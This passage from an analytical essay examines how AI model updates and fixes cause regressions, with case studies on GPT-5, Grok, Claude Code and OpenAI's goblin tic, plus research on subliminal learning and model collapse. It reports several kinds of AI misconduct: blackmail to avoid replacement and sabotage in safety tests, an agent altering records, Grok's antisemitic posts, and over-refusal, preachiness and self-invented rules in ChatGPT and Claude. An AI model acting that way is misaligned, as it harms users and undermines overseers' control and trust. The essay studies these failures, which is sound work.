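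OpenAI also announced that it would withdraw its older models, including GPT-4o. Many users found GPT-5 cold and its answers too short. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that just over 24 hours later, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question". It said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* in Tom's Guide. A user on OpenAI's forum soon complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before.

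The tests OpenAI cited at launch measured sycophancy, and a model can pass those and still seem cold. But it is unclear how much of the reaction was about tone. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the component that chooses which model answers had broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People had also lost a model they were used to. The public reaction was much more lopsided than the results of a comparison by Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI models. In that comparison, evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48 percent of the time and GPT-5 43 percent, with 9 percent ties.

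Losing a familiar personality can matter more to people than the quality of the new one. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after personality updates. According to Landes, in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, the researchers analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major model changes. The share of negative posts rose from 20 to 33 percent in ChatGPT communities, and from 13 to 38 percent in communities for Replika, a companion app that had restricted erotic roleplay over concerns about minors. People who post after an update are probably more upset than those who don't. Still, Replika's users were objecting to a restriction that worked as the company intended, and it would have passed a test of whether it limited erotic roleplay.

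### Grok and the old instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot Grok at least twice in early July 2025. Over the July 4 weekend, it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Late on July 7, an update to code upstream of the chatbot brought a set of deprecated instructions (ones the company no longer meant to use) back into effect. That is xAI's account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company gave no purpose for the second update, so it may not have been a fix at all.

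On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes on X and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people, it named Hitler, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. xAI began deleting posts and said it had acted to stop Grok from posting hate speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours, and later removed the deprecated code, refactored the system and published the new system prompt. It didn't say in its statement what testing the update went through.

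Something similar would happen to the shop if its programmers left an abandoned discount in the code and a change elsewhere switched it back on. If xAI's account is right, this is the clearest case here of harm from an old instruction that nobody deleted.

xAI says it experimented with removing parts of the instructions and found three lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok repeat extremist views already present in a thread.

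Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* notes that the historian Angus Johnston rejected xAI's explanation. Engadget also reports that some of Grok's Nazi references came without any prompting. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can't explain hateful posts in a thread that contained none before. The line about offending people might explain them, but it closely resembles an instruction xAI had deliberately added a few days earlier. The timing favors xAI's explanation, since the problem peaked the day after the second update. To separate the effects of the two changes, xAI would have to compare Grok's answers with neither change, with each alone, and with both, but its statement includes no such comparison.

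xAI also stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of the update, but none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from somewhere else. Czopek reports that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed.

### Three separate problems in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traces the complaints to three unrelated changes, only one of which was the instruction to be brief.

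Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Among other remedies, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, and the company released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, it ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each did. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

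The 3 percent drop is therefore a result on one evaluation and doesn't mean that Claude Code wrote 3 percent worse code overall. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of tasks, or say whether the drop is in percentage points. It also doesn't say how many other evaluations it ran. If it ran many, one could show a drop by chance, though this is less likely because two models showed the same drop.

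Ordinary testing can easily miss a drop of this size. If an agent solves half its tasks and a team tests two prompts on separate samples of 500 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. With about 2,200 tasks per prompt, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and a 3-point drop would start to be distinguishable from chance variation.

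Anthropic adds that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't list. The test is good evidence that the instruction caused harm in that prompt, but the same instruction might be harmless in another.

In the second change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Users disliked this tradeoff more than Anthropic had expected, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

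The third was a programming error. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour, so that resuming it would be faster and cheaper. The program should have done this once per resumed session but did it on every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The error got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions resumed after sitting idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

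Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Its explanation is still more convincing than xAI's, because it specifies the dates, affected models and mechanism of each problem. The company has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to release riskier changes gradually. It also wants more staff to use the same version as the public.

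### Later cases in 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a smaller mistake. In January 2026, the company shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster answers. It also unintentionally shortened a third setting, meant for people who wanted longer reasoning, and restored it 25 days later, on February 4.

OpenAI was also still adjusting ChatGPT's tone. It had made GPT-5.1 Instant warmer by default, and it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January, then more measured in February. In March, OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that GPT-5.2 Instant had sometimes refused safe questions or sounded preachy. When someone asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot, GPT-5.2 Instant began by explaining at length what it couldn't help with. Entrepreneur (2026) reported that users had complained that ChatGPT "infantilized"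 them by assuming they were panicking, and that some canceled their subscriptions.

OpenAI doesn't say what caused GPT-5.2 Instant's preachy tone. It may have been an overcorrection from an October 2025 safety update, in which OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of distress and calm conversations down. But GPT-5.2 Instant was a later model that differed in other ways. OpenAI says that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks.

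These changes resemble the swings of the toy assistant in the previous section, which alternated between refusing too much and too little, but by a smaller amount each round. OpenAI's notes describe ChatGPT's tone only in words, so they don't show whether the swings in its tone are also shrinking.

The newest case concerns GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated it to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from October 7 on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Average answer length in OpenAI's main health test fell by about 12 percent, and scores on health questions fell as well:

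| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The last drop, of 3.05 points, is probably real. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version, and if the old version's was similar, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. OpenAI's testing found these losses, and the company published them on the day of the update. It apparently accepted them in exchange for the new style, and Infobae mentions no repair. The results don't show whether the losses came from shorter answers, less flattery, or something else in the update.

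Developers can change a model's tone without making it less accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3 Instant, which it also made less wordy and preachy, produced 19.7 percent fewer false statements than earlier models on high-stakes topics when answering without web search.

### Sorting the cases

| Change | Kind of failure | A fix, or a general update? | Time until reversal or relief |
|---|---|---|---|
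| Gemini's tuning for variety | Correction that overshot | Fix for faults of earlier systems | About 3 weeks, by pausing the feature |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Interaction between changes | General update | About 5 days |
| GPT-5's tone | Correction that overshot, for some users | New model, with less flattery as one aim | About 1 day until OpenAI promised GPT-4o's return |
| Grok | Old instructions reactivated, according to xAI | Unknown | 16 hours |
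| Claude Code's word limits | Interaction between changes | Fix for wordiness | 4 days |
| Claude Code's lower effort | Correction that overshot | Fix for long waits | 34 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Ordinary software bug | Efficiency improvement | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2's thinking time | Ordinary software bug | General adjustment | 25 days |
| GPT-6 Luna | Correction that overshot, with known costs | Fix for long, flattering answers | No reversal reported by November 2 |

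Some of these labels are debatable. Claude Code's word limits also overshot, and a company that calls a failure an "interaction" may not know which change caused it.

Only about half of the cases are clearly fixes. The GPT-4o update is a good example of changes that interact, but OpenAI wasn't repairing a specific failure when it added the thumbs-up signal. The two ordinary bugs could have occurred in any program with settings and stored data, so they are weak evidence that patching a trained model carries special risks.

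### Counting the fixes that worked

Nine failures are little evidence of how risky fixes are, because nobody outside the companies knows how many fixes were made. The failure rate would be one in ten if there were 90 fixes, and one in a thousand if there were 9,000. Parnas's warning about repairs that introduce more errors than they remove depends on the average number of new errors per repair, which can't be calculated from failures alone.

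Successful fixes are easy to miss because they get a line in the release notes at most. OpenAI's notes list six updates to the behavior or tone of ChatGPT's Instant models between October 2025 and May 2026, and no rollback of any of them. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so the list may be incomplete.

The same gap makes it impossible to tell whether changes are becoming more likely to cause failures, as structural aging would predict. If a company makes three times as many changes as it did the year before and has twice as many failures, news coverage gets worse even though the failure rate per change falls by a third. The cases also come from different products, and none of the companies reports whether later fixes took more work than earlier ones.

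Companies also choose what to disclose, and user complaints are a poor substitute. In autumn 2026, several users accused Claude models of sabotaging their work, particularly on AI research. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам себе придумывает правила* reports that Anthropic denied this and blamed mistakes and excessive caution, in which Claude held too firmly to rules it had made up during long tasks. The dispute doesn't show whether a recent fix was responsible. The developer Drew Breunig pointed out that asking the model doesn't help, because it will almost always apologize after a session goes badly, even if it made the right decision.

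The short repair times are evidence against the idea that these systems are becoming impossible to fix. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o about a day after deciding to. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The owner of an old program often can't revert a change so easily, because customers' data and other programs may already depend on the new version.

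Rolling back a change also undoes its intended improvements. When Anthropic removed the word limits, it gave up one of its remedies for Opus 4.7's wordiness. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it removed the update's flattery but also lost its fresher data. A rollback also requires someone to notice the failure. Grok's posts were obvious, but Claude Code's lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days, even though users began complaining soon after the change.

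## What retraining clears and what it carries forward

Rolling back a change restores an earlier version of a model, but AI companies also replace their models entirely, often several times a year. If each replacement removes the old corrections, the comparison with technical debt largely fails.

### The case against calling it debt

A programmer who inherits the shop's pricing function has to work around every exception already in it. Training a new network from random weights avoids this problem, because those weights contain no earlier corrections. The equivalent for the shop would be to throw away its pricing code and have a machine write a new function from a list of correctly priced orders, without anyone having to understand the old code first.

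Training also fits all the corrections at once, which is how the toy assistant got both of its answers right. A developer who retrains on every correction collected so far gets this benefit each time. On this view, a corrective example is more like a test case than a line of code, and adding more examples improves the next model.

A more capable model may also need fewer special cases, as Anthropic found when it shortened Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models.

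These arguments are convincing for the weights of a newly pretrained model. But a model with a new version number may reuse old weights, and weights are only one of the things a company keeps.

### New weights and old weights

A developer can make a new model by pretraining from random weights, by repeating post-training on an existing pretrained model, or by training a released model further. Only the first removes all the effects of earlier training on the weights. The second removes the effects of earlier post-training but keeps those of pretraining, and the third starts with both.

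Further training can leave old effects in place because it changes only the weights that affect the model's answers on the new data. Suppose the toy assistant has a third weight that affects only answers about paint, and an old correction raised it to 0.4. If the new data contains no questions about paint, the gradient for that weight is zero at every step, and it stays at 0.4. In a real network, most weights affect many answers, so old effects are harder to isolate, but different sets of weights can still fit the same training data and produce different answers to other questions.

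Companies often don't say which method they used. They may also carry old behavior forward on purpose. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines fine-tunes a model on new material, then uses the version from before fine-tuning as a teacher to restore behavior that the fine-tuning erased.

Even a new pretraining run leaves much of a company's earlier work in use:

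| What the company keeps | How it can affect the next model |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Examples correct a fault that the new model never had |
| Reward signals | An old preference shapes new answers |
| Evaluations | A recipe looks worse if it drops a correction that an old test measures |
| Prompts | Instructions compensate for an older model's weakness |
| Behavior specifications | A rule stays after the reason for it has gone |
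| Staff assumptions | People skip a check because it was once unnecessary |
| Text from earlier models | The new model learns its predecessor's habits |

### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI searched its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

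Both words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. An unbiased signal would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. A share of 76.2 percent requires at least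 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and with exactly 21, chance would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 times.

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses with the Nerdy prompt. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt as in responses with it. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Training could therefore have produced this pattern by adding the same amount to a rare word's score in every context, which multiplies its probability by about the same factor in each. For example, if mentions went from 1 in 50 responses to 3 in 50 with the prompt, they would go from about 1 in 4,000 to 3 in 4,000 without it.

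The habit could also spread through data, because developers reuse models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions rose again, even though that model never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblins that the flawed reward signal had encouraged, and published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

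The case shows that a habit can outlast the feature that produced it, but not how the habit reached GPT-5.5. The old reward may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began. The fine-tuning examples alone may have been enough. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights, but if it did, it may have inherited the habit directly. Pretraining on public text that quoted ChatGPT could also have contributed a little. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train versions without the reward, without the examples, and from newly pretrained weights.

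Outsiders could try this on a small scale with the dataset from *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a 2026 study of how fine-tuned behavior spreads across contexts. The study sampled 10,000 user prompts from Tülu 3's training data, had a small model answer them under a shortened Nerdy prompt that also required it to mention a goblin, and kept only the answers that did.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

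A filter for creature words can catch a habit only if it is visible in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others found that a model can pick up a habit from another model's data even when the data doesn't visibly contain it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any response that contains anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining responses, without the system prompt. The student often names owls as its favorite animal.

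One explanation relies on the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, or at worst sideways.

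The toy assistant shows the effect. Suppose a teacher trained only on the poison gas question has both weights at 0.5. A student that starts at zero and copies only the teacher's score for the swimming pool question ends with w₁ at 0.5. This also raises its refusal score for the poison gas question from 0 to 0.5, although nobody trained it on that question. If the student had a separate weight for each question, its poison gas score would have stayed at 0.

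The size of the effect depends heavily on how developers train the student model. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named cats 3 percent of the time after full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and 87 percent of the time after the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which allows each weight matrix to change only in a simple pattern. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues also found strong transfer with full fine-tuning when they used 500,000 sequences. They chose the training speed that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so their figures show possible rather than typical transfer.

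Nief and colleagues found that one student model named wolves 97.9 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 0.9 percent of the time with a different one. A company could easily miss such a trait if it tested the model under only one prompt.

Transfer is much weaker between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. Most of their comparisons used Pythia, a family of small open models:

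| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14% | 2.5 |

The first row resembles further training of an existing model, and the fourth resembles a new pretraining run. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but little transfers through numbers without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for three animals.

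The advantage of related models disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a method that companies increasingly use in post-training. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was less hidden because these probabilities included those for animal names, and removing the names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so they are weak evidence of how much of an earlier correction a large commercial model would inherit.

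### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Ordinary text can carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers can. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, had a Gemma model answer 20,000 general prompts and fine-tuned a Nemotron model on the answers. In a test where an AI can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, Gemma chose blackmail nearly every time. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from 4.7 to 25.8 percent after fine-tuning.

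About 4 percent of the prompts appeared to involve roleplay. Deleting them had no effect on the blackmail rate (26.2 percent), but keeping them and using answers from a model that rarely blackmailed cut the rate to 8.7 percent. A second trait followed the same pattern. A student model fine-tuned on a Qwen model's answers denied about 35 percent of documented facts on topics that China censors, even after a filter removed the only four China-related items it found among the 20,000. Adding 660 prompts on those topics with honest answers lowered that to about 5 percent.

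So deleting the visible examples of a habit may leave it in place, while replacement examples can teach the model something else. This matters for OpenAI's filter, although a tic made up of particular words is easier to find than a tendency to blackmail. But the results vary by model, and the same procedure produced almost no blackmail in a Qwen student. Later work suggests that the student may pick up subtle cues in the text that the filters miss.

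Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* also reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from the same team, traces most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. It doesn't claim this holds for other companies' models. Where it does, old fine-tuning data deserves at least as much attention as old rewards.

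### Models trained on their predecessors' text

Model collapse is the decline of models trained, generation after generation, on earlier models' output. For example, suppose the shop estimates its average order value from 100 real orders with a standard deviation of $50, which gives a standard error of $5. It then generates 100 artificial orders around that estimate, makes a new estimate from those alone, and repeats the process. Each generation adds a new error of the same size, so the estimate's variance after k generations is 25k.

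If the shop instead keeps the real orders and every artificial batch, the newest batch is only 1/k of the data, and its error adds just 25/k² to the variance. The total is

25 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 25 × π²/6, or about 41.

| Generations | Standard error if each batch replaces the last | Standard error if the shop keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 10 | $15.81 | $6.22 |
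| 100 | $50.00 | $6.39 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that accumulating data in this way avoids collapse, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) develops the theory. As *Position* (2025) points out, the share of real data still falls toward zero, so avoiding collapse doesn't always require a fixed share. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several studies found benefits from keeping real data in each generation.

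Keeping the original data limits the damage, but it doesn't make artificial data as good as real data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that, for datasets of the same total size, mixed data generally remains worse than real data unless the artificial share shrinks toward zero. After ten generations the shop has 1,000 orders, and if all of them were real, its standard error would be $1.58 instead of $6.22.

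The errors in this example are random, whereas a reward can push every generation in the same direction. Suppose a new model first uses "goblin" as often as its training data does, and reinforcement learning then raises that rate by half. The next model's data consists of this model's output plus a share h of original text, in which the rate is r₀. The rate r then changes according to

r(next) = 1.5 × [(1 − h)r + hr₀]

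The rate levels off at 3r₀ if half the data is original, but keeps rising if a third or less is. If the developer removes the reward when the rate has reached 3r₀, and half the data is original, the rate falls to 2r₀ in the next generation and 1.5r₀ in the one after. With no original data, it stays at 3r₀, because removing the reward prevents further increases but leaves the earlier ones in the data.

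### Explaining principles instead of listing rules

Developers would have fewer corrections to carry forward if each one covered more cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, can be read as an attempt to achieve this. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. *Claude's new constitution* argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for such principles to use good judgment in new situations. Naur made a similar argument about programmers who have to change a program.

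Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with cultivating good judgment. It is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), and a version was already part of Claude Opus 4.5's training. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and rank responses, and that the document retains some hard constraints, such as a ban on help with biological weapons.

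The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in simulated situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate dropped to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

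A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the one of 85 million. It consisted of conversations in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The AI faces no temptation itself, so these examples resemble the test much less. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Claude didn't revise its draft answers to fit the constitution, the model trained on them misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

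In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the training included no examples of the test situations. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification they had read about first. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and reports that the later stage, fine-tuning on example conversations, was effective in unfamiliar situations, so demonstrations still matter.

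Anthropic's summary *Teaching Claude why* says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. That record overstates the effect of principles, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, as one would expect from a narrow patch. Anthropic has since described other failures in simulated deployments, such as an agent altering records.

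Kutasov and colleagues show that examples with good reasoning can work better than examples without it. They don't compare the old list of principles with the new constitution, or count how many later corrections each required. A long specification can also create maintenance work. If Anthropic revises a section, examples generated from the old wording may contradict the new wording until someone regenerates them.

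### Where the comparison with debt holds

For weights, the comparison depends on whether the developer pretrained a new model or trained an existing one further. A newly pretrained model has no old structure to repair. Further training may leave effects of old corrections that nobody can locate, and the only sure way to remove them is to retrain from earlier weights. The principal is then the cost of that retraining.

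The comparison fits the recipe much better. The Nerdy reward was what Fowler would call inadvertent debt, because nobody knew that it favored goblins. The interest included two investigations and an extra instruction in Codex's prompt. But someone who adds a dataset to a recipe doesn't have to read the existing ones, so a large recipe need not slow them down as tangled code would. The trouble comes instead from conflicts between datasets and from traits that nobody intended to pass on, and many old examples may cause almost none.

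Retraining by itself changes nothing in the organization. Kutasov and colleagues explain that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its safety data was chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents that could send emails, and they think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. The data had aged in Parnas's first sense, because the training had not changed with the world. The Dagstuhl definition excludes debts of people and process, so "lost or outdated knowledge" may describe this better than "technical debt".

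### Removing old corrections as a test

A company could measure these effects by removing old corrections each time it trains a new generation. It would first need a list of the corrections in its recipe, with the failure that prompted each one. Removing corrections one at a time can give misleading results, as it does with instructions in a prompt.

With 39 corrections, a better plan is to train 40 versions in a balanced design, where each correction is present in half the versions and any two are both absent from ten. Every version then contributes to the estimate for every correction. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of s points, the estimated effect of one correction has a standard error of about 0.32s. Comparing the full recipe with a single version that lacks the correction would give a standard error of 1.41s. The calculation assumes that the corrections'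 effects add up, so the company would have to test pairs it suspects of interacting separately. At the earlier estimate of $400 for fine-tuning a small Tülu model, 40 versions would cost $16,000, plus the cost of later stages and tests.

The company should record three things for each generation:

- **Cost.** How many staff hours, failed attempts and processor hours does a new correction of a standard size take with all the old corrections in place, and with half of them removed?
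- **Side effects.** Which other scores change, including over-refusal? Because no standard test revealed the goblins, this should include a comparison of word frequencies with the previous model.
- **Unfamiliar cases.** How does each version handle situations that nobody used to write or select the corrections, both for the original failures and for new ones?

The company should run the whole experiment twice with the same data, starting once from newly pretrained weights and once from the previous model's weights. If old corrections act like debt, new ones should take more work as the list grows and less after half the list is removed. If better models stop needing their special cases, more of the old corrections should have no effect with each generation. Both could happen at once, in which case a company that never removes corrections would be doing extra work because of ones its models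 no longer need. If removing a correction has no effect in the model that starts from old weights but brings the failure back in the newly pretrained one, the old weights had preserved the correction.
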